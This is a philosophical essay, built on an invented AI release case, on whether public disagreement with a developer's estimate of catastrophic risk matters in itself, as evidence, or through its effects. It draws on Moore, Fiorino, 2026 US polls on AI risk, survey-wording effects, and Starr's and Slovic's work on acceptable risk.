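# Whether Public Disagreement with a Developer's Risk Judgement Counts in Itself or Only Through Its Effects

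## The question and the kinds of reason at stake

The developer of a hazardous technology has to decide whether the technology is safe enough to release. The people who would suffer if that judgement is wrong, possibly a great many, may disagree with it. Their disagreement could matter as a sign that the developer has misjudged the danger, or as a warning of trouble ahead. It could also be a claim on the developer that would stand even if the danger were as small as the developer thinks and no trouble followed.

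### An invented release decision

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A developer is about to release a new system. It puts the chance that the release causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, and it accepts a chance of up to 0.5%, so by its own standard it may go ahead. Outside experts put the chance of the same catastrophe at 1% and would accept 0.1%. Among the people whom the catastrophe would hit, the median estimate is 5% and the median limit is 0.01%, and a majority wants the release delayed. (The majority is a separate fact about the case. Two medians do not settle how many people hold an estimate above their own limit.)

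These figures mix two kinds of judgement. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An acceptability judgement is a judgement of whether a risk is worth taking, by some standard of value. The developer's 0.1% figure is a risk estimate, and its 0.5% limit is an acceptability judgement. Testing the system could not establish the limit, because it depends on the benefits of the release and on how much danger one may ask other people to bear for them.

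Setting every estimate against every limit brings out what each party's objection rests on.

| Estimate | Against the developer's limit (0.5%) | Against the experts' limit (0.1%) | Against the public's limit (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's: 0.1% | within it | exactly at it | 10 times over |
| Experts': 1% | 2 times over | 10 times over | 100 times over |
| Public's: 5% | 10 times over | 50 times over | 500 times over |

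The experts object because of their estimate of the risk. If the developer persuaded them to accept its estimate of 0.1%, they would no longer object, because that figure just meets their limit, even though their limit is five times stricter than the developer's. The public would still object if it were persuaded to accept the developer's estimate, because 0.1% is ten times the public's limit. It would also object if it accepted the developer's limit but kept its own estimate of 5%, which is ten times that limit.

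Real disputes divide along this line too. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the opening chapter of a 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, describes several. One concerned dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Under one assumption about how dose relates to cancer, the existing data made a form of dioxin one of the most carcinogenic chemicals known; under another, the same data allowed for it to be much less dangerous. People who agreed entirely about how much cancer is too much could still have disagreed about how dangerous it was. Another dispute concerned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository. Studies of possible leaks had convinced many technical specialists that the site was potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Some opponents thought it unfair to send the waste to a region that had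 no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site, an objection that a better estimate of leakage does not answer.

In its simplest example, the committee compared a 30% lifetime risk of cancer to one person with a 15% risk to each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, and the committee held that analysis cannot determine which is worse.

The distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in an invented case. Shrader-Frechette recounts in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* that in 1994 a review committee faulted recent risk studies from the National Academy of Sciences for failing to keep the assessment of risks distinct from their management. Values also affect the estimates themselves. The National Research Council's committee pointed to the ordinary statistical practice of presuming no effect until the data show one, which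 puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict an activity. These problems don't abolish the distinction, but they do mean that a developer cannot assume its own estimate of 0.1% rests only on fact and the public's 5% only on feeling.

### Three kinds of reason

Suppose the developer takes the majority's wish for delay seriously. It might do so on any of three grounds.

An instrumental reason counts only because of what it will bring about. If overriding the majority would make customers lose trust in the developer, or lead a legislature to pass new regulation, the disagreement is an instrumental reason to wait. An evidential reason counts only because it indicates that something else is true, for instance that the risk is higher than the developer thinks. A reason in itself counts for or against an act independently of any effects and of anything it indicates.

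Public disagreement could matter in itself, through its effects, or as evidence about the risk. People often consider only the first two. But when the developer learns that competent outsiders put the risk at 1%, it has a reason to look at the risk again, whatever the outsiders do next. Their opinion is evidence about the danger, though it doesn't make the system any more dangerous. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good reason to take a coat, although it doesn't cause rain and nobody values low readings for their own sake.

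Two variations on the example separate evidence from effects. In one, most of the objectors believe a forged document, and the developer has traced the forgery. Their opinion is now no evidence about the risk, but they may still boycott the product or sue. In the other, the public's figures come from a confidential poll of people who will never learn that the release took place. No backlash can follow, but if some of them know the system's weak points, their answers are still evidence about the risk. The two kinds of reason also differ in practice, since a good publicity campaign can remove an instrumental reason without affecting an evidential one.

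Evidential reasons are distinct from instrumental ones, even if listening to evidence is a means to a better decision. The reason for asking people is different from the reason their answer supplies. A developer may well consult the public as a means to a better decision, but what it hears counts because of what it indicates, whether or not anyone set out to collect it.

In the example, evidence alone could settle the matter. The developer's limit is 0.5%, so if the outsiders' views should raise its estimate from 0.1% to above 0.5%, the release fails by the developer's own standard and there is no need to consider anyone else's. Whether they should raise it that far depends on how one pools estimates of unequal quality. People disagree about the case where the estimate stays below 0.5%.

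### Isolating the disagreement

One can adapt a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore to find out whether any reason remains once effects and evidence are set aside. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore proposed to decide which things have intrinsic value by imagining each one existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. He meant this method of isolation to guard against two mistakes. The first is to suppose that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. Moore thought that if we imagined a world containing only such necessities, we would plainly see that they have no intrinsic value. The second, which he considered subtler, is to suppose that if one part of a whole has no value alone, the other parts must hold all the value of the whole. For example, an enjoyment may be much better than the pleasure in it would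 be alone, even if nothing else in the enjoyment would have any value by itself.

The test is useless here if applied literally, because a universe containing only a disagreement would have no developer to disagree with. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that the method is meant to keep facts about a thing's external relations from influencing a judgement of its value, and a comparison can do much of that. We can hold effects and evidence fixed, vary the disagreement, and see whether the verdict changes.

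Suppose the developer's 0.1% estimate is correct and already takes in everything that anyone outside knows, so the disagreement provides no evidential reason to wait. Suppose also that a release against the majority's wishes would cause no protest, loss of trust, new law or anxiety, so there is no instrumental reason either. Now compare two publics that differ only in that one wants the release delayed and the other is content with it. If the developer has more reason to wait in the first situation than in the second, the disagreement counts in itself. Otherwise, all the weight it seemed to have came from the evidential and instrumental reasons.

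The stipulations leave open what the public believes. If people still think the chance is 5%, their objection rests partly on an error, and one may be inclined to discount it for that reason alone. The case is cleaner if everyone knows that the chance is 0.1%. The experts then no longer object, since 0.1% is within their limit, but it is still ten times the public's median limit of 0.01%. The method therefore isolates an objection from people who have the facts right, who would bear the danger, and who think it too much to ask of them.

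One weakness of the test is that its result is a considered judgement, and two careful people may judge differently. It is also hard to imagine sincerely that a developer is right about its own product, so people can mistake their lingering suspicion for a principle. Finally, people may disagree about whether a frustrated wish is itself an effect. On some theories of welfare, a person is worse off whenever something she wants does not happen, even if she never finds out. Anyone who holds such a theory will class the frustration as an effect and subtract it with the rest, while others will say that this subtracts what is being tested. It is sensible to state which classification one has used before reporting a result.

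### What a reason in itself does not have to be

"In itself" describes where a reason gets its force, not how strong it is. A promise to meet a friend is a reason to turn up, and it still counts even when a medical emergency on the way outweighs it. In the example, the majority's objection might be a reason in itself for delay, and the release might still be right if many people would die because of the wait. An instrumental reason can also be overwhelming. Someone can therefore think that the objection counts in itself without having decided whether the developer should release.

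A reason in itself may also be conditional. Perhaps the objection counts only if the objectors are exposed to the risk, so that a majority in a country the catastrophe could not reach would give the developer no reason of this kind. The reason would still not be instrumental, because exposure is a condition for the objection to have force rather than an effect of the objection. Similarly, a promise binds only if nobody extracted it by threats, but the absence of threats is not part of the purpose of keeping it.

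Moore's definition of intrinsic value is stricter than this. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own nature. The same thing therefore cannot have intrinsic value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another. By that standard, a disagreement that matters only when the objectors are exposed has no intrinsic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. D. Ross shared this standard, but A. C. Ewing argued that a thing's value as an end may depend on some of its relations to other things. Moore himself thought that right and wrong are not intrinsic in his sense, though they stand in a fixed relation to a kind of value that is. Since the developer's question is about what to do, it is coherent to look for a reason that counts in itself but only under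 certain conditions.

The conditions do affect how one runs the test. The objection and the exposure may matter together even when neither matters alone. Someone who removes the exposure along with the effects will therefore find that nothing of value remains, and will have made the second of Moore's mistakes.

### Fiorino's arguments for public participation

Writers on environmental risk reached a similar division by a more practical route. In his 1990 article *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk*, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments against leaving risk decisions to officials and experts. Tickner and Ketelsen (2001) quote these arguments in *Democracy And The Precautionary Principle*. The substantive argument is that lay judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts, or sounder. Kiss (2014) reports Fiorino's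 explanation that training in a discipline leaves blind spots, in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making*. The normative argument is that rule by experts is incompatible with democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that effective lay participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results.

His division became widely known through the National Research Council's report *Understanding Risk*, edited by Stern and Fineberg (1996). The report's sponsors, which included several federal departments and two industry bodies, had first asked only for advice on translating finished risk assessments into a form that decision makers could use. The committee of 17 concluded that translation was the wrong model, because an assessment that ignores what worries people will not help them, however clearly someone explains it. It recommended that analysis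 and deliberation proceed together from the start, with the affected parties involved. Times Higher Education's *Welcome pointer for the politics of danger*, a review of the report, called this a significant departure from the Council's 1983 guidance, which had promoted separating risk assessment from risk management.

The committee justified that recommendation under Fiorino's headings, in tidier wording than his. The normative rationale was that government should obtain the consent of the governed, and that citizens have rights to take part in public decisions and to know the grounds for them. The substantive rationale was that specialists and officials do not hold all the relevant knowledge. The instrumental rationale was that participation may reduce conflict and increase acceptance of decisions or trust in them. The committee chose "may" deliberately, as it conceded in a later chapter,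 *Deliberation*, that there was little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation.

Broadly, the substantive argument appeals to evidential reasons, the instrumental argument to instrumental ones, and the normative argument to reasons in themselves. This mapping is useful, but it fails in some important places.

Two terms in Fiorino's instrumental argument are ambiguous. "Better results" may mean less litigation, which is an effect of gaining public support, or a more accurate view of the hazard, which the substantive argument already covers. "More legitimate" may mean that people regard the decision as legitimate, which belongs with trust and acceptance, or that the decision-maker has a stronger right to decide, which belongs under the normative heading. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) places democratic legitimacy under the normative heading and acceptance under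 the instrumental one.

Reasons under the normative heading can also be instrumental. A person may defend democratic consent only because governments that seek it make fewer disastrous mistakes. Others value participation for more than its effects. In an earlier review of the literature, *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino reports Brooks's view that lay participation is desirable both for sustaining public acceptance and as "an intrinsic political value". The method of isolation is meant to test this claim of intrinsic value.

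There is a larger gap between participation and disagreement. Fiorino and the committee were defending a procedure for participation, whereas the developer in the example has already asked the public, and the majority has said to wait. If people are owed only a hearing, the developer may listen carefully, give its reasons and release anyway, but it may not do so if they are owed a say over the risk. The consent of the governed suggests that they are owed a say, while a right to take part in decisions is compatible with only a hearing.

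The committee was also writing mainly for public agencies, though it thought its advice on describing risks would serve industrial organisations too. The substantive and instrumental arguments apply to companies with little change, since companies also have blind spots and lose trust. The normative argument is harder to apply because it is based on what a government owes the people it governs, and a private developer does not govern anyone. To use this argument against the developer, a critic must show either that exposing people to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is enough like governing them, or that those exposed have a claim to be asked that does not depend on government.

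## Measuring how far the public disagrees

Unlike the developer in the invented case, a real developer has to find out what the public thinks. It needs to ask each respondent three things: how likely she thinks a stated harm is by a stated date, the highest risk she would accept given what the release offers, and who she thinks should decide. The last question matters because someone can believe that a release is safe and still object to the company deciding alone.

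The estimate and the limit have to come from the same person. Suppose that only three people face the risk:

| Person | Estimate | Limit | Verdict on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.01% | accepts it |
| B | 5% | 10% | accepts it |
| C | 6% | 0.001% | objects |

These three have the same median estimate and median limit as the public in the invented case, where a majority wants delay, yet two of them would accept the release. A developer that asks about estimates and limits in separate polls therefore can't tell from the results how many people disagree with it.

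### What pollsters asked in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, publicly quit over the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. Leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Several organisations polled Americans while this was in the news.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on September 20, and the poll had a margin of error of three percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Of those polled, 55% said a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. When asked to choose, 73% thought it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly than to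 stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought staying ahead was more important.

Two other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most want to slow development but not stop it. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of development. 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast.

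These are large majorities, but it is hard to convert them into the quantities a developer needs, because how much people worry about a catastrophe doesn't show how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% may worry more than someone who puts it at 20%. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,407 US adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also estimated that 68% worried only a little or not at all about negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

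The question about staying ahead comes closer to an acceptability judgement because it sets safety against something else people want. But it doesn't specify how much safety or how much of a lead is at stake, so someone who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance can both choose safety over staying ahead.

The answers on pace are also a flawed measure of disagreement with developers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Any of them who called a slowdown a good thing may have been agreeing with those companies' leaders. Such an answer may show disagreement with what the companies did, but not with the view their leaders expressed.

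Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. About eight in ten in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though around four in ten trusted neither party on AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys, mostly American and British, and similarly found that people generally supported regulation but had only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more in governments. These answers don't show who respondents think should make the final decision on a release. Someone who supports regulation may want officials to write the standards and let companies that meet them decide on each release, or may want every model to require a licence.

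Neither *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) nor the published accounts of the Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls report people's limit, the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The surveys of extinction risk discussed below asked people how likely a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. The closest evidence is a moral question that Eom and colleagues put to 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About a quarter agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits. If they meant it literally, their limit is zero, and no reassurance about the size of the risk would satisfy them. Half disagreed, which suggests that they would accept some risk for some benefit but doesn't show how much.

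### Researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI researchers' answers with 2023 surveys of the British public. The team, at University College London, expected a marked difference between the two groups. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. Of these, 7.6% began the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries.

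The researchers and the public picked the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The public was also more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits (28%, against 9% of researchers). Part of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be a disagreement about benefits. If so, a developer that publishes more safety tests is not addressing what many people object to.

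The comparison is rough, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers came from all over the world, while the public was surveyed in one country a year earlier. The agreement between the two groups also concerns which harms to worry about, not how probable those harms are. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to think that the public worries too much about the risks, which matters when a developer's own staff interpret a poll.

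A small survey suggests that AI researchers and the public may hold similar views on the pace of development. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews, a trade publication, questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Together they make up slightly more than half, about the same as the 55% of Americans who welcomed a slowdown in September. A survey of 103 people is weak evidence, but it does not support a developer who says that only laypeople want to slow down.

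O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The team presented this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. But Karanam, who coded most of the answers, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI and the coders counted those answers separately. More importantly, the outcome that worries a person most may not be the worst one she thinks possible. She can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name disinformation, because she is certain of it and already sees it happening.

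That is how the 3% can be consistent with much more alarming numbers from another survey. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It asks them for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5%. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 people answered the question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded to the survey.

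The two medians don't establish that concern doubled in a year. They may not be comparable, since AI Impacts already got a median of 10% in 2023 from one version of its question. The researchers also gave their 2024 answers nearly two years ago, long before the events that shaped the polls of autumn 2026.

The most useful comparison comes from asking every group the same question. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

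So the public was less worried than the experts about this event. The order was reversed for extinction in 2023, when Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of 15% among the public and AI Impacts found a median of 5% among researchers. The researchers' figure was lower even though their question also covered disempowerment and had no end date. This may be because experts distinguish sharply between a serious accident and the end of humanity, while many other people answer both questions from the same general unease. The samples and years differ too much to be sure. But a developer cannot assume that the public thinks AI is riskier than the experts do, and this may be false for the moderate harms that a release is most likely to cause.

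### How wording moves an estimate of extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts put different versions of its extinction question to separate groups of researchers. When it asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When it asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. Mentioning a mechanism presumably made the outcome easier to imagine.

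Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates with no training in the subject gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower estimates when the question included example odds of other improbable events. In the invented case, the public's estimate is 50 times the developer's. A developer that found such a gap in a real poll would have to check that the questionnaire had not produced it.

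Verbal scales avoid false precision, but many people will evidently call something "not at all likely" while giving it a probability that an engineer would find intolerable. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. When the organisation later asked for a percentage, in June 2023, it estimated that only 13% would answer zero, and the median was 15%. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some of the difference between this and the earlier verbal result may be a real change of opinion, but the surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show how much.

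Such labels can be inexact. Eom and colleagues write in their summary that 48.6% of Americans see AI as "very or extremely risky" for society, but in their table of answers, the same 48.6% chose "mostly risky" or "very risky".

Estimates also depend on what respondents assume and how a catastrophe is defined, so matching figures do not necessarily show agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. Their estimate assumes no further safeguards and covers any catastrophe that causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

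Campaigners and journalists often drop the qualifiers in survey questions when they cite the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI by current methods, described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers surveyed had answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and people might survive being disempowered.

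Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of AI Impacts' question, and O'Donovan and colleagues complain that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain they are. The objection has some merit. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate. A median leaves out the third group. But a developer needs probabilities, since its own decision rests on comparing one with a limit, so it is better to report the refusals alongside the numbers than to stop asking for them.

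### Means and medians

Published figures for the same survey can differ by a factor of three because some people quote the mean and others the median.

| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US adults, 2023 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 10% | 19.4% |
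| AI Impacts, researchers, 2024 | extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 18% |

The mean exceeds the median because answers cannot fall below zero but can rise far above the median. If ten respondents answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 90%, their median would be 5% and their mean 15.3%, close to the figures for the 2023 researchers. Without the 90% answer, the median would still be 5% but the mean would fall to 7%. A figure that depends so heavily on a few respondents deserves suspicion when nine in ten of the people invited to take the survey do not respond.

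Still, the median does not suit every purpose, because it describes the person in the middle and would not change if everyone above her became twice as worried. The share of people whose estimate exceeds a given level, such as the developer's own limit of 0.5%, shows better than the median or the mean how many people think the developer has misjudged the risk. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution for a related reason. The most common answer it received was about 1%, which readers would not expect from a median of 15% or a mean of 26%.

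### What deliberation adds

An ordinary poll records what people think, often about something they have never considered. A deliberative poll is meant to measure what they would think after considering it. The organisers question a random sample of the population and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts who disagree with one another, then answer the original questions again. A comparison group that only fills in the questionnaires helps to show whether the deliberation or the news changed people's minds. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and it produces recommendations instead of percentages.

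Deliberation appeals to a developer because participants have time to understand the question. Few people can say on the telephone whether they would accept a risk of 0.01% but not 0.1%. They might give a meaningful answer after a weekend with the developer's figures, its critics' figures and an account of the benefits.

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how to measure such changes, although it was not a deliberative poll. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his argument that sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89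 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

Respondents answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

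The result is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The audience chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the attendees are missing from the matched sample. The main speaker argued for one side and also co-wrote the study. People who have just heard a persuasive talk may feel they ought to report more alarm. The seven answer ranges were also coarse. The developer's 0.1% and the experts' 1% from the invented case would both fall into the lowest range, "under 5%", which was labelled "very unlikely or impossible".

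Still, the pattern by familiarity suggests that newcomers' estimates change easily, and that an hour with a different speaker might have moved them the other way. That is a reason to select participants at random and give them balanced material, and to hesitate before treating a single poll as the public's settled view. Even a perfect deliberative poll measures only the opinion of a few hundred people who have deliberated. The millions who have not may continue to disagree with them as well as with the developer.

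### From a national poll to a particular release

A poll can refute some claims that a developer might make. With 55% in favour of a slowdown, 13% against and a margin of error of three points, no company could honestly say in September 2026 that Americans were happy for it to move as fast as possible. However, the margin covers only sampling error, not the effects of question wording or of missing people who never answer online surveys. The margin also limits what one can say about trends. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

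It is much harder to infer the public's view of one company's decision from these polls, because their questions concern AI in general or AI companies as a group. A developer with unusually strict safeguards may reply that respondents were thinking of its competitors, and the figures cannot rule that out. A respondent who thinks AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of jobs or schoolwork, and have no view on whether a new model could cause a catastrophe.

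The polls also cover only some of the people at risk. Reuters/Ipsos, CBS News and AP-NORC all polled Americans, but a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill people in other countries. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and that surveys badly under-represent poorer countries. Most Americans could therefore support delay even if most of the people at risk worldwide did not. Support for delay could also be higher worldwide than in the United States, if people who expect few of the benefits are less willing to take the risk once someone explains it to them.

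A developer that really wanted to know could commission a better survey. For the invented release, it would describe the system and its benefits, give its own estimate and the outside experts' estimate, and ask a sample from several countries for four answers:

- How likely do you think it is that this release causes the catastrophe?
- What is the highest chance you would accept for these benefits?
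- If the chance were 0.1%, would you still want the release delayed?
- Who should make the decision?

It would also have to vary the wording and the example odds between groups of respondents, to see how much these affect the answers. The third question matters most, because it comes closest to the objection that the method of isolation identifies. It is also the most likely to fail, since people who distrust the developer may refuse to assume that its figure is correct and use their own instead. Even a clear majority for delay would show only what people want, not whether that majority can bind a private company.

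## Separating mistakes of fact from differences of value

Better evidence about a system might persuade people who have overestimated its risk, but it gives people who accept less risk than the developer does no reason to change their minds. Researchers began trying to distinguish these two kinds of objector in the late 1960s, largely because of disputes over nuclear power. They first studied people's behaviour and later asked people for their opinions.

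### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

Fischhoff observes in *Acceptable Risk* that managers of hazardous technologies perhaps most want to know the acceptable level of risk, because a technology that fell below it could continue undisturbed. Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for this level in accident records. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. If people put up with an activity year after year, its death rate should show how much risk they accept for its benefits. This method is called revealed preference because it infers preferences from behaviour instead of from answers to questions.

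*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes Starr's method. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages and found that risk rose roughly with the cube of pay. He then estimated the risks and benefits of several voluntary and involuntary activities, and thought he saw the same relationship. Under that rule, an activity with twice the benefit is allowed eight times the risk. He also concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that people seem to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

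If Starr was right about voluntary risk, the risks people choose for themselves are a very poor guide to the risks they will let others impose on them. That would weaken a developer's defence that its product is safer than skiing.

But Starr's results were sensitive to how his data were analyzed, as Otway and Cohen found when they reran the analysis. They subtracted $2 an hour from miners' wages to account for what anyone would be paid for working, and the relationship between risk and the remaining pay became a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones it was about 6, but only three usable points remained after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two fitted curves crossed, so there was no stable ratio of 1,000 between them.

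The estimates of benefit were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under a third-power rule, a tenfold error in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, and were more worried about readers who treated his curves as laws of behaviour.

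The main problem, which better data would not remove, is that behaviour depends on both how much risk people think there is and how much they will accept. Someone who uses a product because she believes it is harmless shows only that she thinks its risk is within her limit. She may have a very strict limit and be badly informed. As Otway and Cohen pointed out, accident records show the actual level of risk but not the level that people perceived. The records also don't show whether people had any alternative. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues had similar objections to the method, and in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly instead.

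### What lay people and experts count as risk

The best-known result of this approach came a year later, in *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). The participants were experts in risk assessment and three groups of lay people: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a service organisation. Each participant ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers then compared the scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the items.

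| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation of risk scores with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | rated much less risky than by lay groups | 0.92 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose exactly in line with deaths. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that goes along with variation in deaths, which is about 85% for the experts and between 25% and 38% for the lay groups. The experts apparently equated an activity's risk with the number of people it kills in a year. The agreement between their scores and the death figures is a little less impressive than it looks, because for some items, including nuclear power, the "technical estimate" was itself an inference by experts.

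Lay people might simply not have known the death rates. To find out what else their scores reflected, the researchers asked all four groups to rate the items on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how familiar it is, whether it can kill many people at once, and whether people dread it or can think about it calmly. They also asked how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one. The students' and League members' scores could be predicted almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, from a combination of their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, their dread, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

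Yet the four groups gave similar ratings on the characteristics. Nuclear power came at or near the undesirable extreme on all of them, and the experts agreed that its risks were involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, but they didn't count these characteristics as part of the risk. This is the best evidence in the study that lay people and experts disagreed about more than facts, since they agreed on these points and still gave very different risk scores.

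It is hard to tell from the correlations which features of a risk mattered to people, because they generally judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable too. The direction of influence is also unclear, since people may dread a technology because they think it is dangerous. Finally, a simple formula can fit a group's average judgements even if it fits the individual judgements of few members.

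Calling these features values is a further step. The case is strongest for involuntariness, because no statistic could show that imposing a risk on someone is as acceptable as letting her choose it. A person who treats the two differently has therefore not made a factual mistake.

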